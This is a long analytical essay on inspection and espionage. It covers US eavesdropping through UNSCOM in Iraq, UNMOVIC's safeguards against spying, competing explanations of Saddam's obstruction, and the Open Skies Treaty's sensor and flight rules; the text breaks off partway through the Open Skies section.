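On 23 February the State Department's deputy spokesman, James Foley, dismissed charges of espionage inside UNSCOM as useful only to Saddam's propaganda. On 2 March the Post published Gellman's report on the antennas hidden in UNSCOM's camera relays. The windfall defence could not cover the antennas, because UNSCOM had not authorised them and they reportedly collected ordinary army communications.

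American spokesmen now refused to confirm or deny the spying. When Gellman asked whether it would damage arms control elsewhere, James Rubin of the State Department replied that Iraq was unique, because other states accept inspections voluntarily, and that nobody needed to treat UNSCOM as a precedent. Rubin had a point, since a state that is free to refuse inspectors can bargain over their equipment, which Iraq could not do. But such a state can also turn inspectors away after reading about the antennas.

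Butler's spokesman said only that he had no knowledge of the matter, though the allegations privately distressed him. Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* reported that Annan, Butler and Ekeus all denied knowing of the operation and expressed similar fears for later agreements.

### Whether inspectors' knowledge guided the bombs

The inspections could also have helped American planners choose targets, even without a hidden device. The defence analyst William Arkin obtained the target list for Desert Fox and spoke or corresponded with almost a dozen officers and analysts who knew about the planning. Arkin (1999), in *Desert Fox Delivery Precision Undermined Its Purpose*, an article for the Post, gave this breakdown:

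| Category | Targets listed | Targets hit |
|---|---|---|
| Air defences | 34 | 24 |
| Command and control, including palaces | 20 | 18 |
| Security forces linked to weapons concealment | 18 | 18 |
| Weapons research and production | 12 | 12 |
| Republican Guard | 9 | 9 |
| Airfields | 6 | 5 |
| Economic | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 100 | 87 |

Arkin counted 49 of the 100 targets as parts of the Iraqi regime and only 13 as facilities for chemical weapons, biological weapons or missiles. Washington's stated aim was to damage Iraq's weapons programmes and reduce the threat Iraq posed to its neighbours.

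Arkin wrote that the folders UNSCOM had compiled to inspect particular buildings became the basis for the military's targeting folders. The target list named the barracks of individual battalions of the Special Republican Guard. In the 1991 war the coalition had hit only two sites connected with Saddam's protection, but in 1998 such sites were a fifth of all targets. UNSCOM had cameras at the suspected missile factories and had catalogued the machines there that Iraq could not replace. The American commander, General Anthony Zinni, allowed strikes only on sites that planners had identified with high confidence, and a building that inspectors had walked through would meet that standard easily.

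The evidence has limits. Arkin did not name anyone who had seen UNSCOM's folders reach the planners. American planners also had satellites, defectors and their own intercepts, and they had bombed some of the same places in 1991, including Saddam's quarters at Radwaniyah. Some overlap was likely anyway, because the inspectors and the planners were both interested in the forces that guarded Saddam and hid weapons material. A senior intelligence official told Time that the 1998 listening devices had helped "only moderately", although he had reason to play them down.

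Lynch wrote that it was unclear whether Washington had used the intercepts to select targets, but noted that the bombs had destroyed the headquarters of organisations UNSCOM was investigating and the home of Abed Hamid Mahmoud, who ran the concealment effort. Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* was firmer than Lynch, summarising the January reports as showing that the information had helped Washington aim its attacks. Knowledge from the inspections probably contributed, since Washington had debriefed Americans who served on the teams and the target list was so specific. Nobody has shown that the planners needed that knowledge to choose the same targets.

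### How UNSCOM ended

Butler, expecting an attack, ordered UNSCOM's inspectors out of Iraq on the night of 15 December, and they left the next day, before the bombing began. Many newspapers later reported that Saddam had expelled them. FAIR, a group that monitors the American press, found this error at least five times in the Post, which had reported the withdrawal correctly at the time. It also found it seven times in The New York Times before that paper printed a correction in February 2000.

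Iraq was responsible for blocking inspections. It had stopped them on 5 August and ended monitoring on 31 October, then let the inspectors return in November and obstructed them. After the bombing it refused to readmit them. According to Arms Control Today, Iraq said it would not even discuss the return of international monitors until the UN lifted sanctions.

In early 1999, Vest and Madsen blamed the commission's destruction on the revelations that the United States had manipulated it. Ritter blamed the bombing, telling Weiner (1999), in *The Case of the Spies Without a Country*, that with this attack "the U.S. killed UNSCOM". The order of events favours Ritter's explanation, because the inspectors had left three weeks before the reports of 6 January appeared.

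The Security Council had divided well before that. Russia, France and China wanted to end the search for old weapons, lift sanctions and rely on long-term monitoring, while the United States and Britain insisted on complete disarmament first. At an October 2002 press conference, recorded in the Arms Control Association's *Disarming Iraq*, Carnegie Endowment president Jessica Mathews dated the split to about 1995. She blamed Washington for being unclear about whether it wanted to disarm Iraq or replace its government. Butler's independence was also in dispute before the eavesdropping became news. The Post reported on 17 December that US officials had secretly consulted him about how to word the report that Clinton used to justify the bombing.

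The disclosures made it much harder for UNSCOM to recover from these setbacks. Its defenders could no longer dismiss Iraq's accusations of spying as invented, and Russia had a stronger case for abolishing it. On 4 February Butler announced that he would not seek another term, although he had been under attack in the Council before the reports appeared. Jonathan Tucker, a former UNSCOM biological weapons inspector, said at the same press conference that the revelations, together with reports of Butler's closeness to Washington, had "lost the public relations war for UNSCOM". The designers of UNSCOM's successor also learned from the disclosures which practices to change.

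### The Amorim panel

On 30 January 1999 the Council asked the Brazilian ambassador Celso Amorim to lead a panel on how to restart disarmament and monitoring in Iraq. Eleven of the panel's 20 members came from UNSCOM and three from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). One member was Charles Duelfer, whom the CIA had reportedly told about the hidden antennas. The panel met for one week in February and another in late March, and the Post's report on the antennas appeared between the two sessions.

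The panel concluded that UNSCOM and the IAEA had eliminated most of Iraq's forbidden weapons programmes, though important questions remained, especially about biological weapons. *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels Established* (Amorim, 1999) recommended combining the search for old weapons with a stronger system of long-term monitoring. Inspectors would keep all their rights of access, and the new system would be at least as intrusive as the old one.

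Several of the panel's recommendations addressed the weaknesses that had made spying possible. The panel wanted the UN to employ inspectors directly wherever it could and to limit its use of experts whom governments supplied for free. It also wanted the UN to set specifications for all monitoring equipment, "including power units", buy the equipment independently and have qualified people maintain it. These rules would have made it harder for American intelligence officers to build and service the camera relays. The panel also wanted intelligence to flow only from governments to inspectors, and it ruled out using the monitoring system for any purpose the Council had not set.

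The Council did not act until 17 December 1999, when Resolution 1284 replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission, or UNMOVIC. The resolution kept the inspectors' right to immediate access to any site. It also offered to suspend economic sanctions if Iraq cooperated in all respects for 120 days and made progress on the main remaining disarmament tasks. Four of the Council's 15 members abstained, which weakened the resolution politically but not legally.

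### UNMOVIC's rules on staff, intelligence and data

Hans Blix, a Swedish lawyer and diplomat who led the IAEA from 1981 to 1997, became UNMOVIC's chairman in early 2000. He wrote its organisational plan, which the United Nations (2000) published on 6 April and the Council approved a week later. The table compares his rules with UNSCOM's practice.

| | UNSCOM in practice | UNMOVIC's plan |
|---|---|---|
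| Employment and pay | Governments lent most of the staff and paid them | The UN employed and paid most of the staff |
| Free experts from governments | Common | Only in special circumstances, with the chairman's approval |
| Intelligence coming in | Through several people and offices | Through the chairman and one office |
| Information going out | Debriefings, and film and recordings for governments to analyse | No intelligence to governments; regular reports to the Security Council |
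| Access to stored data | Varied; some governments processed the data first | A central UN database, open to staff who needed particular information |
| Monitoring equipment | Governments supplied and installed some of it | UNMOVIC's technical division obtained, installed and maintained it |

The staffing rule rested on Article 100 of the UN Charter, which forbids UN employees to take instructions from any government and forbids governments to try to influence them. UNSCOM's experts had signed a similar promise, but most still depended on their governments for their careers. UNMOVIC also kept a roster of outside specialists, whom it trained itself and put on UN contracts whenever it called them up. According to UNMOVIC's *Basic facts*, its money came from a small share of Iraq's oil exports, so it did not depend on donations from the governments that most wanted information about Iraq.

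A contract cannot reveal whether someone secretly works for an intelligence agency. In Arms Control Today's *Anticipating Inspections*, an interview from June 2000, Blix said that he would "throw them out" if he found any such people. But The Irish Times' *Blix offers assurances on 'spies'* reported that he had not guaranteed there were none, adding that the Iraqis would not have believed him anyway. By then his team of 270 came from 44 countries and included only 27 Americans. About a quarter of the team had worked for UNSCOM. A wider mix of nationalities makes it harder for any one government to dominate an inspectorate, but also gives more governments a chance to place someone inside.

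Blix handled intelligence with the system he had developed at the IAEA. An official in the new Office for Outside Information would receive reports from governments, assess them critically and show them only to Blix and people he named. Blix told Arms Control Today that the government supplying a report would decide whether inspectors could use it, since a search in the right place might expose the source. These limits gave agencies a reason to share secrets with UNMOVIC, but they also meant that inspectors might not be allowed to act on them.

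UNMOVIC would give governments nothing in exchange for their intelligence. Blix said that it was not in the business of trading intelligence, and that its mandate did not include finding Saddam or Iraq's anti-aircraft guns. This ended the kind of exchange UNSCOM had made with Israel. But Blix's rule could not keep all information from governments. UNMOVIC had to tell them what kind of intelligence it needed, and a well-informed agency could learn something from these requests. UNMOVIC also reported to the Security Council, so the United States, as a member, would receive its findings. Blix contrasted this with the IAEA, whose agreements with inspected states required it to keep their information confidential.

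The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, accepted that UNMOVIC needed to be independent but warned that one-way sharing would make inspections less effective. Inspectors who found a machine with both civilian and military uses had routinely asked the country that sold it for more information. Governments had also used inspectors' findings to prosecute companies that broke export laws. If UNMOVIC stopped sharing such findings, it would lose an important way to trace Iraq's suppliers, and governments would lose evidence against those suppliers.

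### Inspections in 2002 and 2003

Iraq rejected UNMOVIC for almost three years and admitted it only in November 2002, when an American invasion seemed likely. In a report quoted by Britain's Iraq Inquiry, Blix told the Council that by late January 2003 UNMOVIC had carried out about 300 inspections at more than 230 sites, 20 of them new to UN inspectors. UNMOVIC then had 260 staff, including 100 inspectors. Iraq had opened every site the inspectors asked to see, with only one delay.

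Inspectors found a dozen empty warheads designed for chemical weapons, and later about four more. A tip from an intelligence agency also led them to official documents, possibly taken home by a scientist. Blix described these finds in *Interview with Hans Blix*, published in Arms Control Today in June 2003, shortly before he retired. He was inclined to think the warheads were debris from the old programme rather than signs of a hidden stockpile.

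He also recalled that governments had given UNMOVIC little intelligence at first and he had asked Colin Powell, Condoleezza Rice and others for more. The supply improved after the Council passed Resolution 1441 in November 2002 and President Bush met Blix. By January Blix had no complaint about the number of sites agencies suggested, but the suggestions were poor. UNMOVIC visited many of these sites and found something at only three, none of it connected with weapons of mass destruction.

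The early shortage may have resulted from the one-way rule, since agencies had less to gain from helping UNMOVIC than from helping UNSCOM. It probably did not cause UNMOVIC to miss any weapons. RFE/RL reported in 2003 that American-led teams had searched hundreds of sites after the invasion without finding evidence of banned weapons programmes, and those teams could use their own governments' intelligence. The case therefore shows little about how much a one-way inspectorate would miss in a country that did have hidden weapons.

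UNMOVIC had better access than its predecessor. Iraqi officials still occasionally accused its inspectors of spying, but Blix said they never denied access to a site, which they had often done to UNSCOM. He partly credited a more correct and less humiliating style of inspection. The threat of invasion probably mattered more. Mathews had argued that an immediate threat of force was one of three reasons for UNSCOM's early success, and by early 2003 that threat had returned.

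The new rules helped UNMOVIC disagree with the United States, its most powerful supplier of intelligence. While US officials insisted that Iraq had forbidden weapons, Blix warned against assuming that weapons Iraq had not accounted for existed. He came close to saying that Iraq still had anthrax, then decided that the evidence was not compelling. An inspectorate staffed and paid by Washington would have found that position harder to hold, and other governments would have trusted it less.

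UNMOVIC's independence did not give it more time for inspections. Its inspectors left on 18 March 2003, the day before the war began. In *Notes for briefing the Security Council on UNMOVIC's Readiness to Resume Operations*, Blix (2003) recalled presenting a draft work programme to the Council the day after they left. Most Council members later wanted the inspectors to return. The United States opposed any immediate role for them and continued the weapons search with its own teams, although Blix argued that the world would find the results more credible if international inspectors checked them.

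## Whether fear of spying explains Iraq's obstruction

Iraq destroyed most of its forbidden weapons in 1991, then spent years obstructing the inspectors sent to confirm that the weapons were gone. If Saddam obstructed them because he feared they would help someone kill or overthrow him, spying was a large part of why the inspections failed. But Iraq had other possible motives, and several would have led to the same blocked roads and missing papers.

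Researchers can test these motives because Saddam recorded many meetings with his advisers, and the invading forces captured the recordings in 2003. The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team later led by Charles Duelfer, searched for weapons after the invasion and also questioned former officials in detention. The group's account of how Saddam made decisions appears in the CIA's *Regime Strategic Intent* (2004).

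Both kinds of evidence have weaknesses. The detainees feared prosecution, and some blamed colleagues who were dead or had fled. The recordings are better evidence of motive, since the speakers were not defending themselves to American interrogators. But few advisers spoke freely in front of Saddam, and one minister told the Survey Group that arguing against Saddam's stated position would have been suicide.

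### Four explanations

The political scientist Gregory Koblentz argues that in the late 1990s Iraq was protecting the organisations that kept Saddam alive. The Special Security Organization guarded the president and also hid weapons material. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on Koblentz's research, explain that inspectors could not confirm that the organisation had stopped hiding this material without also learning how it protected Saddam.

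Pauly puts more weight on sanctions in *Sanctions with Inspectors* (2025). A threat persuades a government to comply only if the government believes compliance will end the punishment. Pauly calls the difficulty of creating that belief the assurance dilemma. Saddam's circle came to think sanctions would continue whatever Iraq did, so they saw no point in cooperating. Pauly accepts that intrusive searches of security sites also mattered, but finds evidence for this mainly in the later 1990s.

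Braut-Hegghammer (2020), in *Cheater's Dilemma*, describes a dilemma of Iraq's own making, in which each new admission about past weapons made sanctions relief less likely, but continued denial blocked it too. Saddam's government also had trouble getting subordinates to carry out its decisions. According to Pauly's summary of her argument, officials feared that even disclosures Saddam had authorised would anger him.

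The last explanation is that Saddam wanted to deter Iran and other enemies by letting them suspect that he still had the weapons. Iraq had used chemical weapons heavily in its war with Iran in the 1980s, and Saddam believed they had stopped Iranian offensives.

These explanations lead to different expectations about what Iraq would obstruct and when it would relent.

| Motive | What Iraq would protect most | When Iraq would cooperate more |
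|---|---|---|
| Saddam's safety | Palaces, bodyguards and security offices | When inspectors accepted limits at those sites |
| Belief that sanctions would stay | No particular kind of site | When relief seemed close |
| Fear of new admissions | Records and people that could reveal past programmes | When inspectors already knew the secret |
| Deterrence by doubt | Proof that the weapons were gone | When Iran seemed less dangerous |

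### Concealment in 1991

Iraq began by hiding real weapons. It declared part of its missile and chemical programmes and tried to keep the nuclear and biological ones secret. According to the Survey Group, the Special Republican Guard hid missiles, uranium enrichment equipment and technical documents. The inspections were more thorough than Iraq had expected, and in July Saddam ordered his son-in-law Hussein Kamel to secretly destroy large numbers of undeclared weapons.

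Iraq did not document the destruction, so it could not later prove what it had done. Saddam's adviser Amir al-Sa'adi told interrogators that the decision had harmed Iraq as much as the invasion of Kuwait. Ritter (2000), in *The Case for Iraq's Qualitative Disarmament*, wrote that inspectors could confirm that Iraq had destroyed a great deal but not that it had destroyed everything. Resolution 687 required a complete account.

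Iraqi leaders seem to have hidden the destruction because they feared the consequences of confessing. Kamel told the scientist preparing the nuclear declaration to write only about activities the inspectors already knew of. Tariq Aziz thought that admitting to forbidden weapons would give the United States a pretext to attack. Iraq had worked on a nuclear weapon at Al-Atheer, and inspectors demanded that it either explain the buildings there better or have them destroyed. Saddam let the inspectors destroy the buildings, giving up a valuable site rather than admitting what it was for.

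The nuclear scientist Mahdi Obeidi had to disguise a centrifuge laboratory. His staff stripped the building to its frame, removed the topsoil and built a copy without traces of enriched uranium. Obeidi first assumed that Saddam meant to restart the programme, but by 1993, according to Pauly, he had decided that the deceptions were more a reaction to foreign pressure. The Survey Group gave more weight to Saddam's ambitions, because former officials recalled him telling scientists in 1991 to preserve the plans in their minds. Saddam may have had both motives, and either would have led him to hide the papers.

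Saddam's personal safety explains little of this early behaviour. In September 1991, Iraqis tried to stop inspectors from leaving a car park with documents about the nuclear weapons programme. The documents themselves were the danger to Iraq. This kind of obstruction also began more than four years before UNSCOM or the United States started intercepting radio traffic in early 1996.

The belief that sanctions were permanent does not explain Iraq's obstruction in 1991 well either. In a meeting that August, Saddam complained that he had given up everything and received "not even a piece of bread" in return. Pauly treats the remark as an early sign of the assurance dilemma. But Iraq was still hiding its biological programme, and Saddam at first expected sanctions to last no more than three years, so he seems to have been impatient for relief rather than convinced it would never come.

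Saddam's later conduct supports that reading. For two years Iraq refused the long-term monitoring that Resolution 715 required, partly because, according to the Iraq Survey Group, it equated the presence of inspectors with continued sanctions. It accepted the monitoring in November 1993, hoping this would end the embargo. When the sanctions stayed in place, Saddam moved troops towards Kuwait in October 1994 and told his advisers he aimed to get them lifted. He backed down after the United States kept the other members of the Security Council united.

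### Hussein Kamel's defection

By early 1995 Saddam was losing patience. When Aziz reported that inspectors had more questions about missiles, Saddam complained that they kept reopening a file they had closed.

In May 1995, Saddam's advisers met to discuss how much to reveal about germ weapons. Aziz wanted to admit that a biological programme had existed, because Russia and France could not defend Iraq while its account had such a large gap. Kamel was willing to disclose some things but advised against admitting that Iraq had put biological agents into warheads. On 1 July Iraq told UNSCOM that it had produced the agents but denied making weapons from them. In the exchanges Pauly quotes, the advisers worry about what inspectors know and how the Council will react, and nobody mentions Saddam's safety.

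In early August Kamel fled to Jordan, where he told inspectors and American intelligence officers about the biological warheads and a rushed attempt to build a nuclear bomb before the 1991 war. An Iraqi official quickly listed the programmes Kamel knew about and marked those Iraq had not declared. Iraq then declared all of them. On 18 August an officer of the Special Security Organization hinted that inspectors should visit Kamel's chicken farm, where Iraqi officials had just locked boxes of documents, microfiches and computer disks in a henhouse. This allowed the government to hand over its secrets while blaming Kamel for hiding them.

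The defection is close to a natural experiment. Over the next few weeks, the sanctions and the inspectors' powers hardly changed, but Iraq now had to assume that its main secrets were known. Cooperation rose sharply, as we would expect if Iraq had been obstructing inspectors to avoid new admissions. Saddam's concern for his own safety cannot explain the change, since losing a former head of his security services must have made him feel less safe.

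Iraq gained little from its candour. In post-war reviews that Pauly quotes, the CIA concluded that the chicken farm episode was a genuine attempt to come clean and that major concealment operations ended in 1995. But at the time, the size of the biological programme shocked the UN, and Western analysts took the disclosures as proof that Iraq was good at deception and confessed only when caught.

The defection is also evidence that Saddam's government could not count on its own officials. A former nuclear scientist told the Survey Group that about 500 colleagues had to sign statements promising not to hide equipment or documents. The office that dealt with inspectors placed representatives in every ministry and state company to stop violations. A government confident of obedience would not have needed these measures. Pauly nonetheless thinks Braut-Hegghammer blames Iraqi mismanagement too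 much, because foreign governments gave Iraq so little reason to confess.

### The search of the security services

UNSCOM responded to Kamel's revelations by investigating how Iraq had hidden things for so long. The investigation led to the Special Republican Guard, and attempts to inspect the Guard's sites caused standoffs in March and June 1996, according to the Washington Institute, an American think tank. The case for Koblentz's explanation is much stronger from this point on.

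Coe and Vaynman, citing Koblentz, report that almost all the visits Iraq obstructed involved presidential or security sites. On the captured tapes, senior officials discuss whether granting the inspectors' latest request would endanger the government from within. If Iraq had obstructed inspectors only because it thought cooperation was useless, it would have had little reason to single out these sites. The inspectors' focus on them must account for part of the pattern. But UNSCOM's biologists were also repeatedly searching vaccine plants, breweries and university laboratories, where, Ritter wrote, they found no meaningful evidence of forbidden work.

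Saddam's fear for his life was extreme, and it grew after Kamel's defection and an attempt in December 1996 to kill his son Uday. Saddam said he had many palaces built so that the Americans could not work out where he was. Even the commander of the Special Republican Guard, which protected the palaces, needed written permission to enter one. Saddam is therefore unlikely to have welcomed foreigners with cameras into them.

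Harmless secrets could also look like evidence of banned weapons. During a surprise inspection, UNSCOM discovered that the Special Security Organization had a Biological Activities Staff. The name suggested germ weapons, but Ritter later wrote that the unit only tested food and other things that came into contact with Saddam and senior officials. The Survey Group also found that the organisation ran a laboratory to test Saddam's food.

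In June 1996 Rolf Ekeus tried to separate the two kinds of secret by promising Aziz that inspectors would respect Iraq's "legitimate" security concerns. Iraq promised access to all sites but kept obstructing inspectors. This counts somewhat against Koblentz's explanation, but Iraq had little reason to trust Ekeus's promise. That same month, a CIA-backed coup plot collapsed while CIA officers were serving on an inspection team in Iraq.

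Iraq's leaders were also giving up on sanctions relief. At meetings between November 1995 and January 1996, Vice President Taha Ma'ruf said the decision on sanctions now depended on American politics rather than technical or legal questions. Saddam told his advisers more than once that Iraq could "have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors". The CIA's later reviews found that Iraqi leaders took the new investigation as proof that Washington was using the weapons issue to remove them. If that was the American aim, cooperation would not end sanctions and might help the people trying to overthrow Saddam. Pauly's and Koblentz's explanations therefore support each other in this period.

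### What Iraq knew about the eavesdropping

Iraq's concealment was one reason for the eavesdropping, since Ekeus approved the radio scanners to find out how Iraq was hiding material. The eavesdropping could then have made Iraq more obstructive, but only if Iraq knew or suspected it was happening.

Iraq had good sources. Koblentz reports that it listened to supposedly secure telephone calls and obtained copies of faxes between inspectors in Baghdad, New York and Vienna. By early 1998 at the latest, it knew that UNSCOM was working with Israeli intelligence. Iraqi agents had also penetrated the 1996 coup plot.

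None of this proves that Iraq had discovered the scanners or the antennas in the camera relays. Iraq would probably have displayed a hidden American antenna if it had found one, because it would have been strong evidence for Iraq's complaints to the Security Council. The press reports that confirmed the eavesdropping appeared only in January 1999, five months after Iraq suspended inspections, so they had no part in that decision. They may help explain why Iraq refused to readmit UNSCOM.

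Saddam may not have needed proof of spying to suspect the inspectors. *The CIA misread Saddam*, an October 2004 press account in The Vindicator, reported that he greatly overrated the CIA's ability to spy. Someone who assumed that American intelligence was everywhere would have suspected even entirely honest inspectors, so it is hard to say how much of his fear came from actual spying.

### The break in 1998

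American officials gave Saddam more reasons to think that compliance would not end sanctions. In March 1997 the US secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, said Washington disagreed with governments that wanted sanctions lifted once Iraq met its weapons obligations. Her position was hard to reconcile with the bargain in Resolution 687. Ekeus later said that his strategy could work only if the UN could credibly offer to remove sanctions, and that lifting them would have done American leaders too much political damage.

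In October 1998 Congress passed the Iraq Liberation Act, which made it US policy to overthrow Saddam. Iraq had already suspended inspections on 5 August, so the Act did not cause the suspension, but it may have contributed to Iraq's decision to end monitoring on 31 October. The CIA later concluded that the Act had deepened Iraqi suspicions.

Pauly quotes a recording from a week before Iraq broke with the inspectors. Saddam said that Iraq had carried out 95 per cent of what the resolutions required and that the last five per cent might take another ten years. He worried that even his comrades might think he was still hiding weapons, and assured them that Iraq had "nothing; not even one screw". He expected the United States to bomb Iraq but broke with the inspectors anyway. The recording is strong evidence that he had lost hope of Iraq being declared free of banned weapons.

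Fear of spying does not explain why Saddam acted in 1998 rather than earlier, since he had been drawing the same conclusion since 1995. Duelfer suggested two further reasons in The Foreign Service Journal (2010). Saddam had learned early that the worst he could expect for obstruction was continued sanctions and limited air strikes. Until 1998 he also hoped for a reconciliation with Washington, and senior Iraqis repeatedly asked Duelfer how to bring one about. Once they saw how badly the Monica Lewinsky scandal had weakened President Clinton, Duelfer wrote, they forced the dispute over inspections to a conclusion.

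### Iran and deterrence by doubt

The Survey Group concluded that Saddam thought he had to bluff about his weapons, above all because of Iran. He told his interrogator that inspections might expose Iraq's weakness, and compared this to striking a warrior's wrist to disable the whole arm. He believed Iran was more cautious because the UN was unsure what weapons Iraq had.

But Saddam said this after his capture, when strategy was a more flattering explanation than fear or confusion. His cousin Ali Hasan al-Majid said Saddam never discussed deception as a policy. Another former minister thought pride had kept Saddam from admitting that the weapons were gone. The Survey Group found that no Iraqi decision-maker had described Iran as an imminent threat between 1991 and 2003.

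Pauly found no new support in the captured records for the theory that Saddam obstructed inspectors to keep Iran unsure whether he had banned weapons, and Coe and Vaynman think the post-war investigators misread his motives. Saddam gave many sensitive orders orally and to very few people, so a bluff could have left little trace. But Iraq publicly denied having the weapons and, after Kamel's defection, handed over boxes of records about them. Saddam may have welcomed Iran's uncertainty but obstructed inspectors for other reasons.

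### The return of inspectors as a test

Iraq's behavior in late 2002 is hard to explain with any of these theories. Washington was openly discussing Saddam's overthrow, so he had more reason than ever to fear inspectors and less reason to expect relief from sanctions. Yet Iraq readmitted them and opened the sites they asked to see. Pauly acknowledges that his theory doesn't explain this. Duelfer's point about the consequences of obstruction fits better, because Iraq now risked an invasion rather than a few days of bombing.

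Saddam gave way reluctantly. He opened a discussion with senior colleagues by ruling out reconnaissance flights, interviews with scientists and visits to palaces. Vice President Taha Yasin Ramadan eventually approved the flights himself while Saddam was in seclusion. In a summary of her later research, Braut-Hegghammer argues that the leadership still feared that new admissions would strengthen the case for war, and that it found making subordinates cooperate harder than outsiders realised.

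### How much spying contributed to the failure

Fear of spying explains the confrontations over palaces and security offices between 1996 and 1998 better than any other motive. It explains much less of the concealment before Kamel defected. The eavesdropping itself explains even less, since it started late and Iraq may have known little about it.

Better protection for Saddam's secrets would not have filled the gaps in Iraq's account of its weapons. In June 1998 UNSCOM was still asking about chemical warheads, the nerve agent VX and missing production equipment. Many of these questions remained open because Iraq had lied in its early declarations and destroyed weapons without keeping usable records. Even a complete account might not have ended sanctions, given what Albright had said.

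Iraq had hidden laboratories and documents for four years for reasons other than Saddam's security. Coe and Vaynman therefore go further than the evidence allows when they argue that, without the danger to his security, Iraq would have had no reason to refuse even the most intrusive inspections. But they are right that wider access could have made up for some of the missing records. Ritter proposed judging Iraq by whether it could still make and use such weapons, rather than whether it could account for every old shell. Inspectors could have determined this if they had enough freedom to search, including where Saddam most feared them.

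American analysts also misunderstood the refusals. A CIA review from January 2006, which the National Security Archive (2012) obtained after almost six years, faulted the analysts for not looking at events through "an Iraqi prism". They took Iraq's secrecy as a sign that it still had weapons, and gave too little weight to how a frightened dictatorship without weapons would behave.

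## How the Open Skies Treaty controlled and shared aerial images

In Iraq, American crews flew the UN's surveillance aircraft, and the film went to Washington before the inspectors saw it. The Open Skies Treaty gives the observing country much less freedom. It has rules for the cameras, the aircraft, the crew, the route, the film and the copies, and most of these rules let the observed country check compliance for itself.

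### From Eisenhower's offer to the treaty

According to an encyclopaedia entry on the *Treaty on Open Skies*, Eisenhower proposed in 1955 that Washington and Moscow give each other full descriptions of their military facilities, then let each other's aircraft check the descriptions from above. The Soviet Union already knew where most American strategic sites were, so it stood to learn much less than the United States. It also had some reason to object that overflights were a form of espionage. The Congressional Research Service points out that before satellites, the same aerial photographs served both intelligence and confidence-building.

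Negotiations began in February 1990, nine months after President Bush revived the idea. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, the United States and its NATO allies first wanted to allow any imaging sensor and to let each alliance keep its pictures to itself. American officials feared that shared pictures would show Warsaw Pact governments how their own forces looked from the air and help them hide those forces better.

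The East European governments could no longer depend on the Soviet Union for sensors and did not want to, so they insisted on access to equipment as good as anyone else's. Because Western export controls covered the most advanced sensors, NATO could offer equality only by limiting its own equipment. Once the negotiators had set precise limits, any government could work out what a foreign aircraft would see, whether or not it received the pictures, so NATO's main argument against sharing lost its force. The Warsaw Pact's collapse strengthened the case for sharing, because its former members wanted pictures of Russia and no longer had an alliance for pooling them.

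### What the sensors may see

The *Treaty on Open Skies* permits four kinds of sensor, all of which must be commercially available to every party. It defines ground resolution as the smallest distance between two objects that still appear separate, so a smaller number means a sharper image.

| Sensor | Finest resolution allowed | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Still cameras | 30 cm | Detailed daylight photographs, up to 50 km either side of the flight path |
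| Video cameras | 30 cm | Moving pictures that the crew can view during the flight |
| Infrared line scanner | 50 cm | Differences in heat |
| Sideways-looking radar | 3 m | Images through cloud and in darkness, over a strip up to 25 km wide |

At a resolution of 30 cm, an analyst can count vehicles and usually tell a tank from a lorry. A tank 7 metres long and 3.5 metres wide covers about 23 by 12 resolution widths in a photograph but only about two by one in a radar image, which is enough to show that something is there but not what it is. The Congressional Research Service explains that the sensors can monitor airports, railways and industrial plants but cannot reveal sensitive details of equipment such as electronics. No permitted sensor can photograph the inside of a building, and a single flight cannot show what happened at a base the day before.

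A camera's resolution depends on its height, so a limit on the camera alone would not be enough. Before a type of aircraft can fly missions, other parties may send experts to examine it on the ground and in flight. The aircraft photographs a target of black and white bars of different widths, and the experts find the narrowest bar they can distinguish. As a rough example, a camera that resolves 15 cm from 1,000 metres will resolve about 30 cm from 2,000 metres, so it must stay above 2,000 metres to comply with a 30 cm limit. The aircraft cannot fly observation missions until the experts agree on the certification report.

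By the 2010s, the treaty's limit on camera resolution no longer hid much from a rival with good satellites. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Open Skies Treaty* (2017) notes that commercial images were already more detailed than the treaty allowed. Davis, in *The withdrawal of the United States from the Treaty on Open Skies*, a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's 2021 yearbook, adds that satellites follow fixed orbits and cannot photograph through cloud. Most parties also had little or no access to satellites, so an aircraft could still give them pictures they would not otherwise have had.

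### Dividing up the flights

Each party has a passive quota, the number of flights it must accept each year. The largest by far are 42 for the United States and 42 shared by Russia and Belarus. Germany, France, Britain, Italy, Canada, Turkey and Ukraine have 12 each, and Portugal has two. A party may not fly more flights than it must accept, although it can take over another party's unused flights if the country to be observed agrees.

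No party may make more than half of the flights that another must accept. Spain, for example, must accept four flights, so no country can make more than two of them. A party may also make no more than half of its own flights over any one country. According to the US government's commentary on the treaty, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), this rule keeps a few states from monopolising the flights.

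Governments negotiate the division of flights every year in the Open Skies Consultative Commission, which includes all the parties and decides by consensus. The first division gave other countries 28 flights over Russia and Belarus, eight of them American. Russia and Belarus could have claimed eight flights over the United States but asked for four, and used the rest of their flights over Canada and Western Europe. Under an informal agreement, NATO members did not ask to fly over one another.

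Sharing also lowers the cost of taking part. Countries can join the same flight or borrow an aircraft and its sensors (Congressional Research Service, 2016).

### One flight from notice to departure

Suppose Germany wants to photograph army bases in western Russia. The treaty sets these time limits:

| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Germany announces its visit | At least 72 hours before arrival |
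| Russia acknowledges the notice | Within 24 hours |
| Russia inspects the aircraft | No more than 8 hours, ending at least 4 hours before the flight |
| Germany presents its route | After arrival, at least 24 hours before the flight |
| Russia accepts the route or proposes changes | Within 4 hours |
| Germany completes the flight | Within 96 hours of arrival |
| The German team leaves Russia | Within 24 hours of completing the flight |
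| Germany sends all parties a report | Within 7 days of leaving |

The first notice includes the arrival time, the approximate length of the flight and the name of everyone on the team, but not the route. Russia therefore has at least three days to suspend a sensitive exercise anywhere in the country, but may have only one day to hide equipment at a particular base. Germany must choose its team from a list it has already sent to the other parties, and Russia may reject anyone on it within 30 days of receiving it. Iraq had no similar veto over UNSCOM's inspectors. The veto does not necessarily keep intelligence officers off the aircraft, because the treaty does not exclude any profession, although the list gives each person's function.

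The German aircraft lands at Kubinka, an airfield near Moscow, with covers over its camera openings. The crew cannot remove the covers from inside the aircraft, and both sides check them on arrival and before departure. The covers and checks keep the Germans from taking extra pictures on the way in or out.

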